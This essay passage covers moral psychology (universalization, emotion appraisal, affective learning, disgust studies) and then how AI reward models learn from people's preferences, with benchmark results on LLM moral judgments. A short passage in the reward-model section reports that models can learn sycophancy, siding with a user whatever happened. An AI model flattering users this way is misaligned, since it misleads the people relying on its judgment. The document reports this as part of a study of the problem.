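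The proportion who approved varied widely from case to case. The researchers conclude that no simple rule explains the verdicts, not even "you may jump the queue if you don't want what people are queuing for", which would allow the spoon but not a second soda. That is probably true of the group. But if half the participants followed one simple rule and half followed another, the average would also vary by degrees, so the averages can't show that each person weighed several considerations. The study also shows which considerations went with which verdicts, but it doesn't test predictions about new cases.

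Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, came closer to prediction by working out the consequences independently of what participants said. They made a video game in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the queue to get it faster. For each of 39 maps, a computer simulated what would happen if all eight headed straight for the water. On an open map they would all reach it easily, but where the only way in was a narrow path, they would block one another. The simulation also measured how much the character who left the queue helped or delayed the others.

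In one map, a character slips into a narrow path ahead of the others. This reduces the group's total time and makes the finishing times more equal, while delaying the others only slightly. Participants still judged it wrong. They may have done so because, in the simulation, everyone would have been worse off if they had all tried it.

A formula that combined universalization with four measures of the actual outcome had a correlation of 0.89 with the average verdicts, compared with 0.84 without universalization. But the researchers chose the formula's weights to fit these same 39 maps, so a close match was partly guaranteed. Under the formula, leaving the queue is also *more* acceptable when it makes the finishing times less equal, other things being the same. Hardly anyone would give that as a reason, and the result is probably a side effect of fitting five overlapping measures to so few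 maps.

A better test would be to keep the weights fixed, draw new maps and publish the predicted verdicts before anyone sees the maps. It would also help to ask people outside the United States, because all but one of the people who judged the characters had grown up there. *How universal is universalization?*, a preprint, reports a video-game study with 2,652 participants in 20 countries. Universalization played an important part in moral judgments in every country, but its strength varied. Weights fitted to Americans would therefore probably predict judgments elsewhere inaccurately, even if people there were considering the same things.

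## Are moral emotions themselves a way of responding to reasons?

The experiments on universalization mostly measured verdicts, and a person could judge John's fishing hook or a queue-jumper with little feeling. But Boudon's thesis is also about feelings. Many psychologists and philosophers now think that Ana's anger at Ben is itself a way of taking in what he did. If her anger were instead just a by-product of her verdict, or a disturbance that sways it, only the verdict could rest on reasons.

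### The evaluation inside an emotion

According to appraisal theories of emotion, people evaluate events in light of what they care about, usually without noticing, and their emotion depends on the evaluation. On this view, the same event can make one person angry and another sad because they evaluate it differently. The psychologist Magda Arnold proposed such a theory in 1960, and Richard Lazarus and others developed the idea. The theories differ on what people evaluate, but most include whether the event is good or bad for the person, who or what caused it, whether anyone meant it to happen, and whether anything can be done about it.

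On Tuesday evening, Ana thinks that she has lost something important and that Ben caused the loss by choosing to stay at home. People who see an event this way typically feel angry. If she then finds out that she told Ben the wrong day, she will probably feel embarrassed or guilty, because she caused the loss herself. If a flood had closed the road, she would just be disappointed. She misses the appointment in all three cases, so the unpleasantness of missing it can't explain why her emotions differ.

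Some appraisal theorists think the evaluation causes the emotion. Others think it is part of the emotion, so that Ana wouldn't count as angry at Ben unless she saw him as having wronged or slighted her. On both views, asking whether feeling or thinking produced her verdict is misleading, because the feeling already depends on a good deal of information. *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, an overview of the field, describes a general move away from a sharp division between cognition and emotion. Haidt would not object to this move, since he counts intuition as a kind of cognition.

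But the evaluation in an emotion is not always a reason that the person holds. A man who is terrified during take-off may know that flying is safe, even though his fear represents the flight as dangerous. Similarly, someone may feel guilty about working on Sunday although she sees nothing wrong with it.

Some of the evidence also has a problem. Psychologists have often asked people to remember being angry or guilty and to describe how they saw the situation. People know what anger is usually about, so they may give the expected answer, much as Nisbett's participants invented explanations for tolerating electric shocks. Changing the facts and seeing whether the feeling changes, as with Ben's crash, provides better evidence.

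*Emotional Appraisal is not Memory* argues against the idea that only sophisticated emotions such as guilt respond to information in this way, while fear and disgust are cruder. On the view it criticises, basic emotions are products of evolution, and their appraisals come from a closed-off memory system that Pavlovian learning adjusts, as when a dog learns to expect food after a bell. The paper argues that decision science has since identified a new form of Pavlovian learning, and that this removes the supposed difference between basic and more cognitive emotions. If that is right, even a quick gut feeling may draw on much more than old associations.

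### How feelings could learn what matters

The philosopher Peter Railton has made the most ambitious case for trusting such feelings. He uses "the affective system" to mean the brain processes that make things feel good or bad, promising or dangerous. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), titled in reply to Haidt's emotional dog, he argued that this system learns flexibly rather than producing fixed reactions to triggers.

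Much of this learning depends on prediction errors. A prediction error is the difference between how good or bad the learner expected an outcome to be and how it turned out. A simple rule for learning from it is

V(new) = V(old) + α(r − V(old))

V is the value the learner expects from an action, r is the value of the outcome, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one outcome changes the expectation.

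Suppose a small boy has no expectations about shoving people, so V starts at 0, and α is 0.2. He shoves another child, who bursts into tears, and this upsets the boy enough to count as −10. The prediction error is −10, so V drops to −2. The next time he shoves someone and makes them cry, the error is only −8, and V drops to −3.6. A third shove takes it to −4.88. After twenty shoves, V is about −9.9, and he learns almost nothing from making one more child cry. By then the thought of shoving someone feels bad straight away, though he may not remember any of the occasions that made it so.

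The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the boy minds when another child cries. Railton's explanation, which he traces to Hume, is that people simulate what others feel and care about it for its own sake. In *Moral Learning* (Railton, 2017), he cites evidence that by nine or ten months, babies have begun to attend to a distressed person instead of just becoming distressed themselves. He also mentions children who become vegetarians at about six and say they want to reduce the suffering of animals. Their families eat meat, so they can't simply have copied their parents.

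If moral learning depends on affect, people whose affective learning is impaired should have trouble with it. Railton cites the neuroscientist James Blair's work on people with psychopathic traits, who are poor at learning from bad outcomes and so fail to anticipate harm to themselves as well as to others. Railton suggests that psychopathy may be more of a learning disorder than people realise. This fits his theory, but other differences in people with psychopathic traits could also explain their behaviour.

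A good decision depends on both how likely an outcome is and how good or bad it would be. Railton points to recordings from single neurons in monkeys, which suggest that their brains track risk and reward separately and then combine them. He compares the monkeys to children who speak grammatically without being able to state any rules of grammar, and he doesn't suppose that the monkeys do arithmetic. There is no such single-neuron evidence for humans, but brain scans are consistent with similar processing.

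Railton replied to Haidt that Julie and Mark were playing Russian roulette with their relationship, as Greene (2017) reports in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the siblings had a 10 per cent chance of ruining the relationship, at a value of −100, and a 90 per cent chance of an enjoyable night worth 5. The expected value was then 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 5 = −5.5. The story's happy ending doesn't change those odds, and a student who feels that the siblings shouldn't have done it may be responding to the risk they took.

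But a negative expected value shows at most that the siblings were foolish, and people who condemn incest usually mean more than that. Also, if Railton's explanation were right, people would mind much less as the risk fell. With only a 1 per cent chance of ruin, the expected value in the example would be almost +4. Anyone who believed the risk was that low and still felt just as strongly would have to be responding to something other than the expected value.

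On Railton's account, an intuition is a conscious summary of the output of a large unconscious model, like a native speaker's sense that a sentence sounds odd. He illustrates this with a fictional defence lawyer, whose story Greene retells. In a murder trial, she presents overwhelming evidence in her usual detached style but increasingly senses that she is losing the jury. She drops the style, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling made her give up a habit, so it was not a reflex.

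The philosopher James Woodward and the neuroscientist John Allman defended a related view in 2007 and 2008. They too argued that sophisticated learning produces moral intuitions, so an intuition can carry information that the person who has it has never put into words. For example, someone who has worked with the same people for years may sense, before she can say why, that a joke would humiliate one of them. Woodward and Allman also thought that the scientific findings limit when philosophers may legitimately appeal to intuition.

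### What was the feeling trained on?

The boy who has learned not to shove people has stored a single number for the value of shoving, without the reason that people get hurt. Learning theorists call this model-free learning. In model-based learning, a person keeps track of what leads to what and can work out the value of an action afresh. Railton notices both in himself when the bulb in his cellar burns out. He still flips the switch as he sets off down the stairs to replace the bulb, even though he knows it doesn't work.

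Fiery Cushman has suggested that this is why people refuse to push the man off the footbridge. A lifetime of seeing violent shoves end badly has given shoving a strongly negative value, which stays the same even when a shove would save five people. In another study, Cushman and his colleagues found that people disliked firing a fake gun at an experimenter's face and hitting a trouser leg with a hammer, even when they knew the trouser leg contained only a plastic pipe. They knew neither act would hurt anyone, so harm gave them no reason to hold back.

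Such feelings can also be slow to change. Suppose the boy, whose V for shoving is now −9.9, pushes a friend out of the path of a bicycle, and this counts as +10. V rises only to about −5.9, so the next shove of that kind will still feel bad, even though he did the right thing. His aversion began as a response to something that matters, but it no longer matches the reasons in the case he faces.

Railton doubts that habit can explain all our intuitions about trolleys. Habits fade when they stop being rewarded, but philosophers who have thought about the footbridge for decades still feel that pushing the man is worse than throwing a switch. Railton also polled his students about a different case. You are getting off a crowded bus beside a large man when a suicide bomber runs at the closing doors. If you push the man into the bomber, both will die on the pavement; otherwise, the bomb will kill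 the bomber and five passengers inside. Of 42 students, 70 per cent said they should push and 28 per cent said they shouldn't, although the push is as violent as the one on the footbridge.

This was an informal poll in an ethics class, as Railton says, and the two cases differ in many ways. Cushman could also reply that model-free learning attaches values to actions in particular kinds of situations, and that people have learned to feel differently about force when someone is attacking them. But the poll suggests that the thought of shoving an innocent man to his death doesn't by itself determine people's verdicts.

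Greene accepts that people learn many of their moral intuitions, and he has moved away from his earlier suggestion that evolution gave us a specific emotional response to harming someone at close quarters. But he thinks that learning intuitions does little to make them trustworthy. Good learning needs representative cases, so someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may be useless at ice fishing in Manitoba. It also needs feedback that matches what the learner really values. Greene imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a tasteless poison that builds up slowly. Each meal rewards the rat, so learning to get the food more effectively makes it die sooner.

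In Greene's view, people meet the first problem in strange hypothetical cases that their experience hasn't prepared them for. They meet the second when groups disagree, because each group may simply have trained its members to feel that its own ways are right. He adds that a feeling can be flexible while someone is acquiring it but inflexible when she has to decide, so that she can overrule her horror at pushing the man but can't make it go away.

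Railton concedes most of this. He writes that intuitions based on poor or biased experience will be poor or biased themselves, and gives prejudice as an example. Children seem to have absorbed their society's implicit biases by about the age of six, and children from stigmatised groups often absorb negative stereotypes of their own group. He is hopeful because learning can also undo the damage. Prejudice against gay people declined quickly once many people realised they already had gay friends and colleagues. Greene says that he and Railton differ mainly in emphasis, though Greene thinks people give their moral intuitions far too much credit.

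*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* raises the objection against Woodward and Allman as well as Railton. It accepts that surprisingly sophisticated learning produces our intuitions, but argues that philosophers who use an intuition in an argument must still give some reason to trust it. This seems right, because even sophisticated learning will produce many bad intuitions if it learns from bad information.

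It is hard to tell how good the teaching was. Ana has heard hundreds of excuses and later learned that some were false, so her suspicion of a thin excuse has had plenty of correction. It is much less clear what would correct a mistaken feeling about eating meat or charging interest. If the only feedback is other people's approval, she will learn what they approve of. Her feeling could still have reasons behind it, since Boudon's thesis allows those reasons to be bad ones.

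### Huckleberry Finn and the pull toward helping Jim

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that Jim is Miss Watson's property, so he thinks that helping Jim is stealing from her and is wrong. He writes a letter to tell her where Jim is, then tears it up.

Readers usually admire Huck for this, which is puzzling if we judge what moved him only by his explicit beliefs. Coetsee, in *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons*, argues that Huck deserves moral credit only if he helped Jim because of the moral reasons to help, not by accident. Since Huck doesn't believe that they are moral reasons, there must be a way to appreciate a reason without that belief. Coetsee thinks Huck does it by feeling. Something like Jim's equal standing as a person strikes him as directing him, with a certain authority,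 to help.

Coetsee compares Huck to a young jazz pianist who knows no music theory. When the band plays a G-seventh chord in a particular way, she feels drawn to ease into a C-major-seventh. She has heard a musical reason for playing the next chord, though she has never thought of it as one and couldn't explain it.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly has a simpler explanation: Huck cares about the things that are moral reasons, whether or not he sees them as moral reasons. Coetsee objects that someone could care about these things in the wrong way. For example, Silas sees a man in pain and wants the pain to stop, but only because he has a fixation on pain, like a person who can't see a purple balloon without wanting to pop it. Juliet also wants the pain to stop, and can explain this only by saying that she is a softie. Neither can give a moral argument, but the man's suffering matters to Juliet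 in a way that it doesn't to Silas.

Coetsee also considers the suggestion that Silas differs from Juliet in how he would behave. In reply, Coetsee imagines a Silas who gets an itch whenever he sees pain and rushes to help because helping relieves the itch. This example is less convincing, because we naturally suppose that Silas, unlike Juliet, would walk away if somebody gave him an ointment. Coetsee stipulates that the two could have exactly the same dispositions, but it is hard to know what to say about a man who behaves just like Juliet in every possible situation and differs only in what it feels like.

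Even if a felt pull is how Huck appreciates his reasons, people can feel the same kind of pull toward things they have no good reason to do. Coetsee describes a man who, after a religious conversion, feels solemnly bound to return a sacred object to its pedestal. Someone outside his religion may think he has no such obligation. Coetsee allows for this by using "appreciation" to mean a way of seeing something as a reason, whether or not it is one. Huck's conscience also troubles him for wronging Miss Watson. We side with the pull to help Jim because we think Jim is a person and nobody's property, and the strength or quality of Huck's feelings can't establish that.

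Huck is a better example for Railton than for Boudon. His verdict that he is doing wrong has transsubjective reasons behind it, because it rests on premises that almost everyone in his town would accept. But his sympathy for Jim responds to a better reason, which many of his neighbours would have rejected and which he couldn't have retrieved if asked. Boudon could say that Huck has reasons on both sides and hasn't yet reached an equilibrium, but then Huck's sympathy is not a conclusion from reasons he expects others to accept.

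A sceptic might say that Huck helps Jim just because he likes him. If Huck were a real boy, we could find out whether he would also feel drawn to help a runaway he had never met, or one who had been unkind to him. If he felt nothing for them, friendship would be the more likely explanation.

### Disgust that has nothing to do with the case

Suppose Ana is furious about a parking ticket when she hears about the football match, and her anger makes her judge Ben more harshly than she otherwise would. The ticket is no reason to blame Ben, and she would be embarrassed to learn that it influenced her. If unrelated feelings often changed people's verdicts like this, that would count against Boudon's thesis for the same reason that framing effects do. Psychologists have mostly used disgust to test whether this happens.

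In a 2005 study, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain ordinary word. These people later judged wrongdoers more severely when the story about them contained that word. Some even found fault with a student representative who was only trying to choose interesting discussion topics. In 2008 Simone Schnall and her colleagues, including Haidt, reported that people made harsher moral judgments after being exposed to a foul smell, a filthy desk or a disgusting film. In some of the experiments, though, only people who paid close attention to their bodily sensations showed the effect. Kendall Eskine and his colleagues reported in 2011 that people were more condemning after a bitter drink than after water or a sweet drink.

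Other researchers failed to find the effect. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, therefore combined all the experiments they could find, published or not, in which researchers induced disgust before or during a moral judgment task. Across 50 effects, disgust made verdicts slightly harsher (d = 0.11, half the corrected estimate for framing). The effect was strongest when the disgust came from a taste or smell.

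Landy and Goodwin also saw some signs of publication bias, as in the framing research. When they corrected for it, the estimate fell to −0.01, which is effectively zero. Such corrections are uncertain because nobody knows exactly which results are missing. But even the uncorrected estimate is probably too high, since they regard it as an upper limit.

Later experiments mostly confirmed their doubts. Eleven laboratories repeated the bitter-drink study with 1,137 participants, compared with 57 in the original, and in 2020 they reported no clear effect. This was a fair test because tastes had seemed to work better than most other methods. In two other experiments, with 87 and 510 participants, induced disgust did not make neutral acts seem wrong or wrong acts seem worse. The analysis provided evidence that disgust had no effect, rather than merely failing to detect one.

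People who are easily disgusted tend to be morally critical, but this doesn't show that disgust makes them so. *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2019) found that sensitivity to many other feelings also goes with extreme judgments, including judgments that aren't moral. Someone who shudders at a dirty sink may be morally critical because they react strongly to most things.

These results count against a crude sentimentalism on which people base moral verdicts on whatever they are feeling at the time. They also remove one reason to think that irrelevant emotions easily change moral verdicts. They don't show that reasons produce the verdicts, since verdicts produced by habit or hidden bias could be just as unaffected by a bad smell.

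The experiments also don't show that disgust *at an act* has no influence. A person in a smelly room may realise where her disgust comes from and discount it, whereas someone who reads about Julie and Mark is disgusted by what they did. Hume and Smith were interested in feelings of this second kind. Smith's spectator resents what Ben did to Ana, and his theory doesn't imply that a bitter drink would make her resent it more. The experiments also provide little evidence about anger, which contains a judgment about who is to blame and so seems more likely than disgust to affect a verdict on Ben.

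*What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* reviews other approaches, including research on whether wrongdoing itself evokes disgust and whether disgust responds to moral content. But even if wrongdoing evokes disgust, the disgust might merely follow the verdict. To test whether it contributes to the verdict, researchers would need to reduce people's disgust at an act without changing what they believe about it. Medical students might make this possible, because they get used to handling corpses. Researchers could ask them about the cannibalism story before and after a year of dissection, and check whether their beliefs about what we owe the dead had changed. If the students were much less disgusted but held the same beliefs and condemned the act as firmly as before, their verdicts probably hadn't depended on the disgust.

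## What does an AI system learn from people's moral verdicts alone?

If people can't state many of the considerations behind their moral judgments, programmers can't simply write them into an AI system. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes this argument about values in general, by which he means any systematic preferences. He thinks people rely on most of their values without being aware of it, so nobody could formulate them fully and precisely enough for a computer. King Midas had a similar problem when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, forgetting that he also wanted to eat and to hug the people he loved.

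Even with a complete list of considerations, a programmer would have to decide how much each one counts and whether they simply add up. In ethics they often don't. Ben's promise, for example, would count for little if Ana's brother had threatened him into making it. Heylighen concludes that nobody could specify human values completely. Researchers can still write down some implicit considerations one at a time, as Levine and her colleagues did with universalization, but their formula for fishing hooks doesn't account for threats or promises.

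Developers train AI systems on people's judgments. Explanations are expensive to collect, so the data often consist of bare verdicts, in which a person picks the better of two options.

### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Chatbots run on language models, which learn to predict text from very large amounts of it. Developers then adjust the model so that people approve of its answers. In the usual method, people choose which of two answers to the same request they prefer, and developers train a reward model on their choices. The reward model scores each answer by estimating how much people would approve of it. Finally, developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

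Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the mathematics. Let r(A) and r(B) be the scores of two answers. The Bradley–Terry formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. It is 0.5 if the scores are equal, 0.73 if A scores one point more than B, and 0.88 if A scores two points more.

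Developers don't know the scores in advance. They start with a model whose scores are more or less arbitrary, work out how probable it makes each choice that people actually made, and adjust it to make those choices more probable. Formally, they minimise

L = −Σ ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

where the sum covers all the comparisons. A choice to which the model gave a probability of 0.73 adds 0.31 to L, and a choice to which it gave only 0.27 adds 1.31. Training therefore changes the scores most where the model confidently expected the opposite choice.

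Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities. If a developer added ten points to the score of every answer to a request, the model would fit people's choices just as well. Pairwise choices can therefore show that people find one wage fairer than another, but not that they find either wage fair. Ana's verdict that Ben acted wrongly isn't a comparison, so a developer would have to turn it into one to use it, for example by asking whether Ben behaved worse than a friend who phoned to cancel.

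A probability of 0.73 is also ambiguous. It could mean that everyone is slightly unsure, or that 73 per cent of people are certain of one answer and the rest are certain of the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that a chatbot trained on the average may serve some groups badly.

### Danger or danger without honour?

Boudon thought that people in eighteenth-century Britain wanted miners to earn more than soldiers because miners risked their lives without getting any glory for it. Suppose that a reward model has to learn what people think about fair pay, and that its only data are answers to the question of which of two jobs deserves more money. Here are two hypotheses about what people care about:

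- Danger. A job scores 1 if it is dangerous and 0 if it isn't.
- Unhonoured danger. A job scores 1 if it is dangerous and the danger is not repaid in honour. Otherwise it scores 0.

People first compare miners with clerks. Under both hypotheses, miners score 1 and clerks score 0, so the probability that a person will favour the miners is 0.73. If 730 out of 1,000 people favour the miners, both hypotheses fit the result perfectly. They would fit just as well if a million people answered in the same proportion, so collecting more answers to this question can't show which hypothesis is right.

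Comparing miners with soldiers does help to show whether people care about danger or about unhonoured danger. If they care about danger, miners and soldiers both score 1, and the probability that a person favours the miners is 0.5. If they care about unhonoured danger, miners still score 1 but soldiers score 0, and the probability rises to 0.73. If seven out of ten people favour the miners, their answers are about 2.2 times as probable if people care about unhonoured danger as they are if people care about danger. If 73 out of 100 favour the miners, the answers are about 59,000 times as probable.

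| Comparison | Danger | Unhonoured danger |
|---|---|---|
| Miners over clerks | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Miners over soldiers | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Miners who receive medals over clerks | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The last row again supposes that miners receive medals. People who had cared about unhonoured danger all along would then see no special reason to pay miners more than clerks, but a reward model that had learned to score danger would still favour the miners. The model would match people's verdicts about miners and clerks only until their reasons led them to a different verdict.

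The comparison with soldiers also doesn't prove Boudon right. Adam Smith attributed the high pay of colliers to hardship and dirt. If we count soldiering as clean work, a hypothesis that scores jobs by dirt also gives miners 0.73 over both clerks and soldiers. To rule it out, someone would have to ask about a dirty but safe job. Each useful question depends on someone having thought of a reason people might have, and the verdicts don't include a list of possible reasons.

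### When two features usually occur together

Features in real data are rarely as strongly correlated as danger and lack of honour are when people compare only miners and clerks. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that features can be separated with enough data unless they are perfectly correlated. They ran an experiment to see how much a partial correlation matters.

The researchers used a collection of chatbot answers with separate scores for truthfulness and following instructions. They invented a judge who gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and following instructions three quarters, and used these weights to generate the judge's choices between answers. They trained the reward model on the texts and the choices, but not the scores. In some training sets the two qualities were uncorrelated, and in others truthful answers also tended to follow instructions. They then tested the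 model on new pairs that had either the same correlation as the training set or a negative one. The table gives the percentage of choices the model predicted correctly, where guessing would get 50.

| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs with the same correlation | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| New pairs with a negative correlation | 64.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

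A developer who tested the model only on data like its training data would hardly notice a problem, because accuracy falls by less than two points from left to right. When the correlation reverses, accuracy falls by almost seven points. Part of the gap between the rows must have another cause, since the model did worse on the second kind of pair even when the two qualities had been uncorrelated in training. Such correlations are plausible, since truthfulness and following instructions have a correlation of 0.63 in the full collection of answers.

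The same paper describes a problem that arises because people often judge answers to requests they wrote themselves. Someone testing whether a chatbot is helpful asks it for help, while someone testing whether it is harmless tries to make it do harm. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three kinds of reward model on data in which each group of judges had seen only its own kind of request. They then had the models predict how each group would judge answers to the other group's requests. All three models got just under 55 per cent right.

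Length is a familiar example of a feature that reward models pick up in this way. Good answers are often longer than bad ones, so a model can learn to reward length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes how lengthening the answer to a mathematical problem may then change its score without improving the solution. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, by Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), lists sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, among the other features that reward models exploit. Sycophancy seems the more serious problem for moral questions. If Ana asks a chatbot whether she is right to be angry with Ben, she will probably prefer an answer that takes her side, whatever happened on the road to the hospital.

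### The Deep Value Benchmark

Early research on moral judgment in machines mostly measured how well a model could reproduce people's labels. In *Contextualized moral inference*, Xie, Hirst and Xu (2020) trained simple classifiers to sort short descriptions of behaviour into moral categories such as unfairness and disloyalty. For one set of 132 wrongs, the best classifier chose the right category 66 per cent of the time using the whole sentence and 59 per cent using only the main verb. In another set, it misclassified a description of a man cheating his family out of their money as unfairness rather than disloyalty. Xie and colleagues think words such as "cheats" caused the error.

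Larger datasets followed. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, mention ETHICS and Delphi, both from 2021, which tested commonsense moral judgments, and Scruples, a collection of real anecdotes that people disagree about. In 2022 Zhijing Jin, Sydney Levine and colleagues tested language models on exceptions to rules, which Levine had also studied in people, and found that the models did not apply rules flexibly in new situations. Those models are now very old, but even for newer ones, a high score on these datasets shows only that a model gives the verdicts people give, and it could do that for the wrong reasons.

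In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test around the problem of the miners and clerks. They imagine a healthcare assistant that sees you choose doctors who take time to explain your options, and who all happen to specialize in family medicine. If the assistant has learned that you value making your own decisions, it will recommend any doctor who explains things well. If it has learned only that you choose family doctors, it may steer you away from a surgeon you would have liked.

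The test works like this:

1. The researchers pair two values with two superficial features. The values include moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and not harming others, and social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition. The features include formal and informal language.
2. They show a language model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. The user might always prefer an AI assistant that avoids harm and speaks formally to one that promotes justice and speaks informally.
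3. They swap the features. The user must now choose between an informal assistant that avoids harm and a formal one that promotes justice, and the model has to predict the choice.

The score is the proportion of predictions that follow the value. A model that always followed the value would score 1, one that always followed the superficial feature would score 0, and one that guessed at random would score about 0.5.

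Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The overall score was 0.30, and every model scored below 0.5, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Showing a model 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, as one would expect, since every further example fits both explanations equally well. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. When the models were asked to reason step by step, the score fell to 0.25, and the superficial features often appeared in their reasoning. Telling the models outright to go by the deeper value raised the score only to 0.33.

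All of these predictions are consistent with the examples, since someone who always picks the formal, harmless assistant may well care about formality. So the test measures which explanation a model tends to adopt when the evidence doesn't favour either, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable answer. The model's tendency still matters in practice, because people who choose a careful doctor would usually be annoyed if their assistant learned only their preference for the doctor's speciality.

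To check their materials, the researchers also told human participants which value the user held, and the participants predicted the matching choice in 91 per cent of 200 trials. This figure doesn't show how people would do on the models' task, because the models had to work out the value for themselves. When the researchers told the models which values the options expressed, they too were highly accurate. The models apparently understood the values well enough, but didn't recognise them as what the user's choices had in common.

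The nine models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The researchers also gave the examples in a prompt rather than training the models on them. The results show what these models tended to assume, and a reward model trained on many real choices could do better or worse.

### Good verdicts from a confused model

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether language models keep moral goodness apart from other kinds of goodness. They started with 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral. They added grammatical mistakes to some versions and an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist, to others. They asked people and models to rate the sentences for morality and grammar, and also asked the models to rate them for economic value.

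People's ratings of grammar barely correlated with morality (0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). In Qwen2.5 7B, a fairly small open model, the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of one about spending one's retirement savings on clean water for villages at 9.29. Its ratings of economic value correlated much more strongly with morality (0.73) than with actual prices (0.24).

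The same model's moral ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's (0.97). A developer who checked only its moral verdicts would not have noticed that it was confusing moral goodness with correct grammar or a high price. Cho and colleagues found the confusion with grammar mainly in open models, but some closed ones, including GPT-5.4 nano, confused morality with price. They reduced the confusion by interfering with the part of the models' internal activity that represented morality, which suggests that this part had been distorting the other ratings.

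Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, searched 14 open models for the components that produce moral verdicts. A model given the words "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", for example, may continue with "justified" or "wrong", and researchers can find components that push it towards either word. Liga and colleagues compared pairs of phrases that differ morally with pairs that differ in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of the evidence. The components that carried the moral verdicts carried the others to about the same extent. Another set of internal features that had seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally" in the prompt.

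A model with shared components may still respond to moral reasons. Some psychologists think that people also judge wrongs and bad manners with one general capacity. After a few examples, the models could name the standard at stake, such as morality or etiquette, for 81 to 92 per cent of the phrases. But when the researchers removed the internal signal that carried this information from eight of the models, the preference for the morally better phrase weakened by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of them. This is more troubling than the shared components, because these seven models had the information but it contributed little to their verdicts.

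That resembles a person who can give a good reason that isn't the one she acted on. Caution is warranted, though, because the eight models were small, with at most three billion parameters, and a model may store the same information in more than one place, so that removing one copy has little effect.

### Do models change their verdicts when people do?

If an AI system had learned people's reasons, it should change its verdicts in the same contexts as they do. Sauter and Schirmer tested this in their study of March 2026. They began with 302 dilemmas in which someone could do some good by breaking a moral rule. In one of them, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers then added one of three kinds of context:

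- Consequences. The text mentions that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- Emotion. It describes the hostages' terrified screams and pleas on a recording.
- Relationship. The hostages are the reader's own family.

22 models answered the dilemmas 60 times each, with the wording and the order of the options varied so that the results wouldn't depend on one particular phrasing. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule when the context was added, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that started out strict about rules shifted about as much as the others.

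The researchers also surveyed 132 people, most of them European, on 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw only one version of each dilemma. The table shows how many percentage points people and two of the models moved towards breaking the rule. The figures for the models come from the larger set of dilemmas.

| Context added | People | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 8.3 | 5.3 | 17.5 |
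| Emotion | 10.5 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| Relationship | 12.2 | 4.7 | 6.1 |

People's verdicts shifted most when the victim was someone close to them, whereas most models' verdicts shifted most when the text spelled out the consequences. The difference is suggestive, but the survey was too small to establish that relationships affected people more than consequences did. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for people's average shift were 4 to 13 points for consequences and 5 to 19 for relationships, so the two effects could easily be equal.

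Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether models and people shifted on the *same* dilemmas, and found that they mostly didn't, or did so only loosely. GPT-4o mini agreed with people most often on the original dilemmas (13 of 20), and its shifts correlated with theirs at 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the context. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with people on only 7, but followed their shifts more closely when the researchers added consequences (0.52) or emotion (0.61). For GPT-5.1, the correlations were close to zero. A model that gives the same verdicts as people on the original dilemmas may therefore not change them as people do when the context changes.

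These correlations probably understate how well the models did. If the four versions of each dilemma were spread evenly among participants, only about 33 people judged each version. Chance would then typically change the measured shift for a single dilemma by about 12 points, as much as the average shift. Even a model that responded to context exactly as people do would not have matched the measured shifts perfectly.

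In dilemmas where soldiers have orders to stand down while civilians are in danger, all three contexts moved people a long way towards disobeying but hardly moved the models. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that developers have trained models so thoroughly to follow instructions that the models also give heavy weight to an order inside a story. If so, the models have learned to favour obedience, which usually goes with good answers, and they do so even where people see a reason to disobey. In another dilemma, about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, hearing about the harm a ban would prevent shifted people's answers moderately but completely reversed those of some models.

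It isn't obvious that a model should copy every change in people's verdicts. The gang's further crimes are a new and relevant fact. The screams add little that readers couldn't have guessed, so a change of verdict could be a framing effect. But the recording could also have made readers take seriously a danger they had only noted before. People also disagree about how far family ties can justify breaking a rule. The study measures how much people's verdicts change, but not whether they have good reason to change them.

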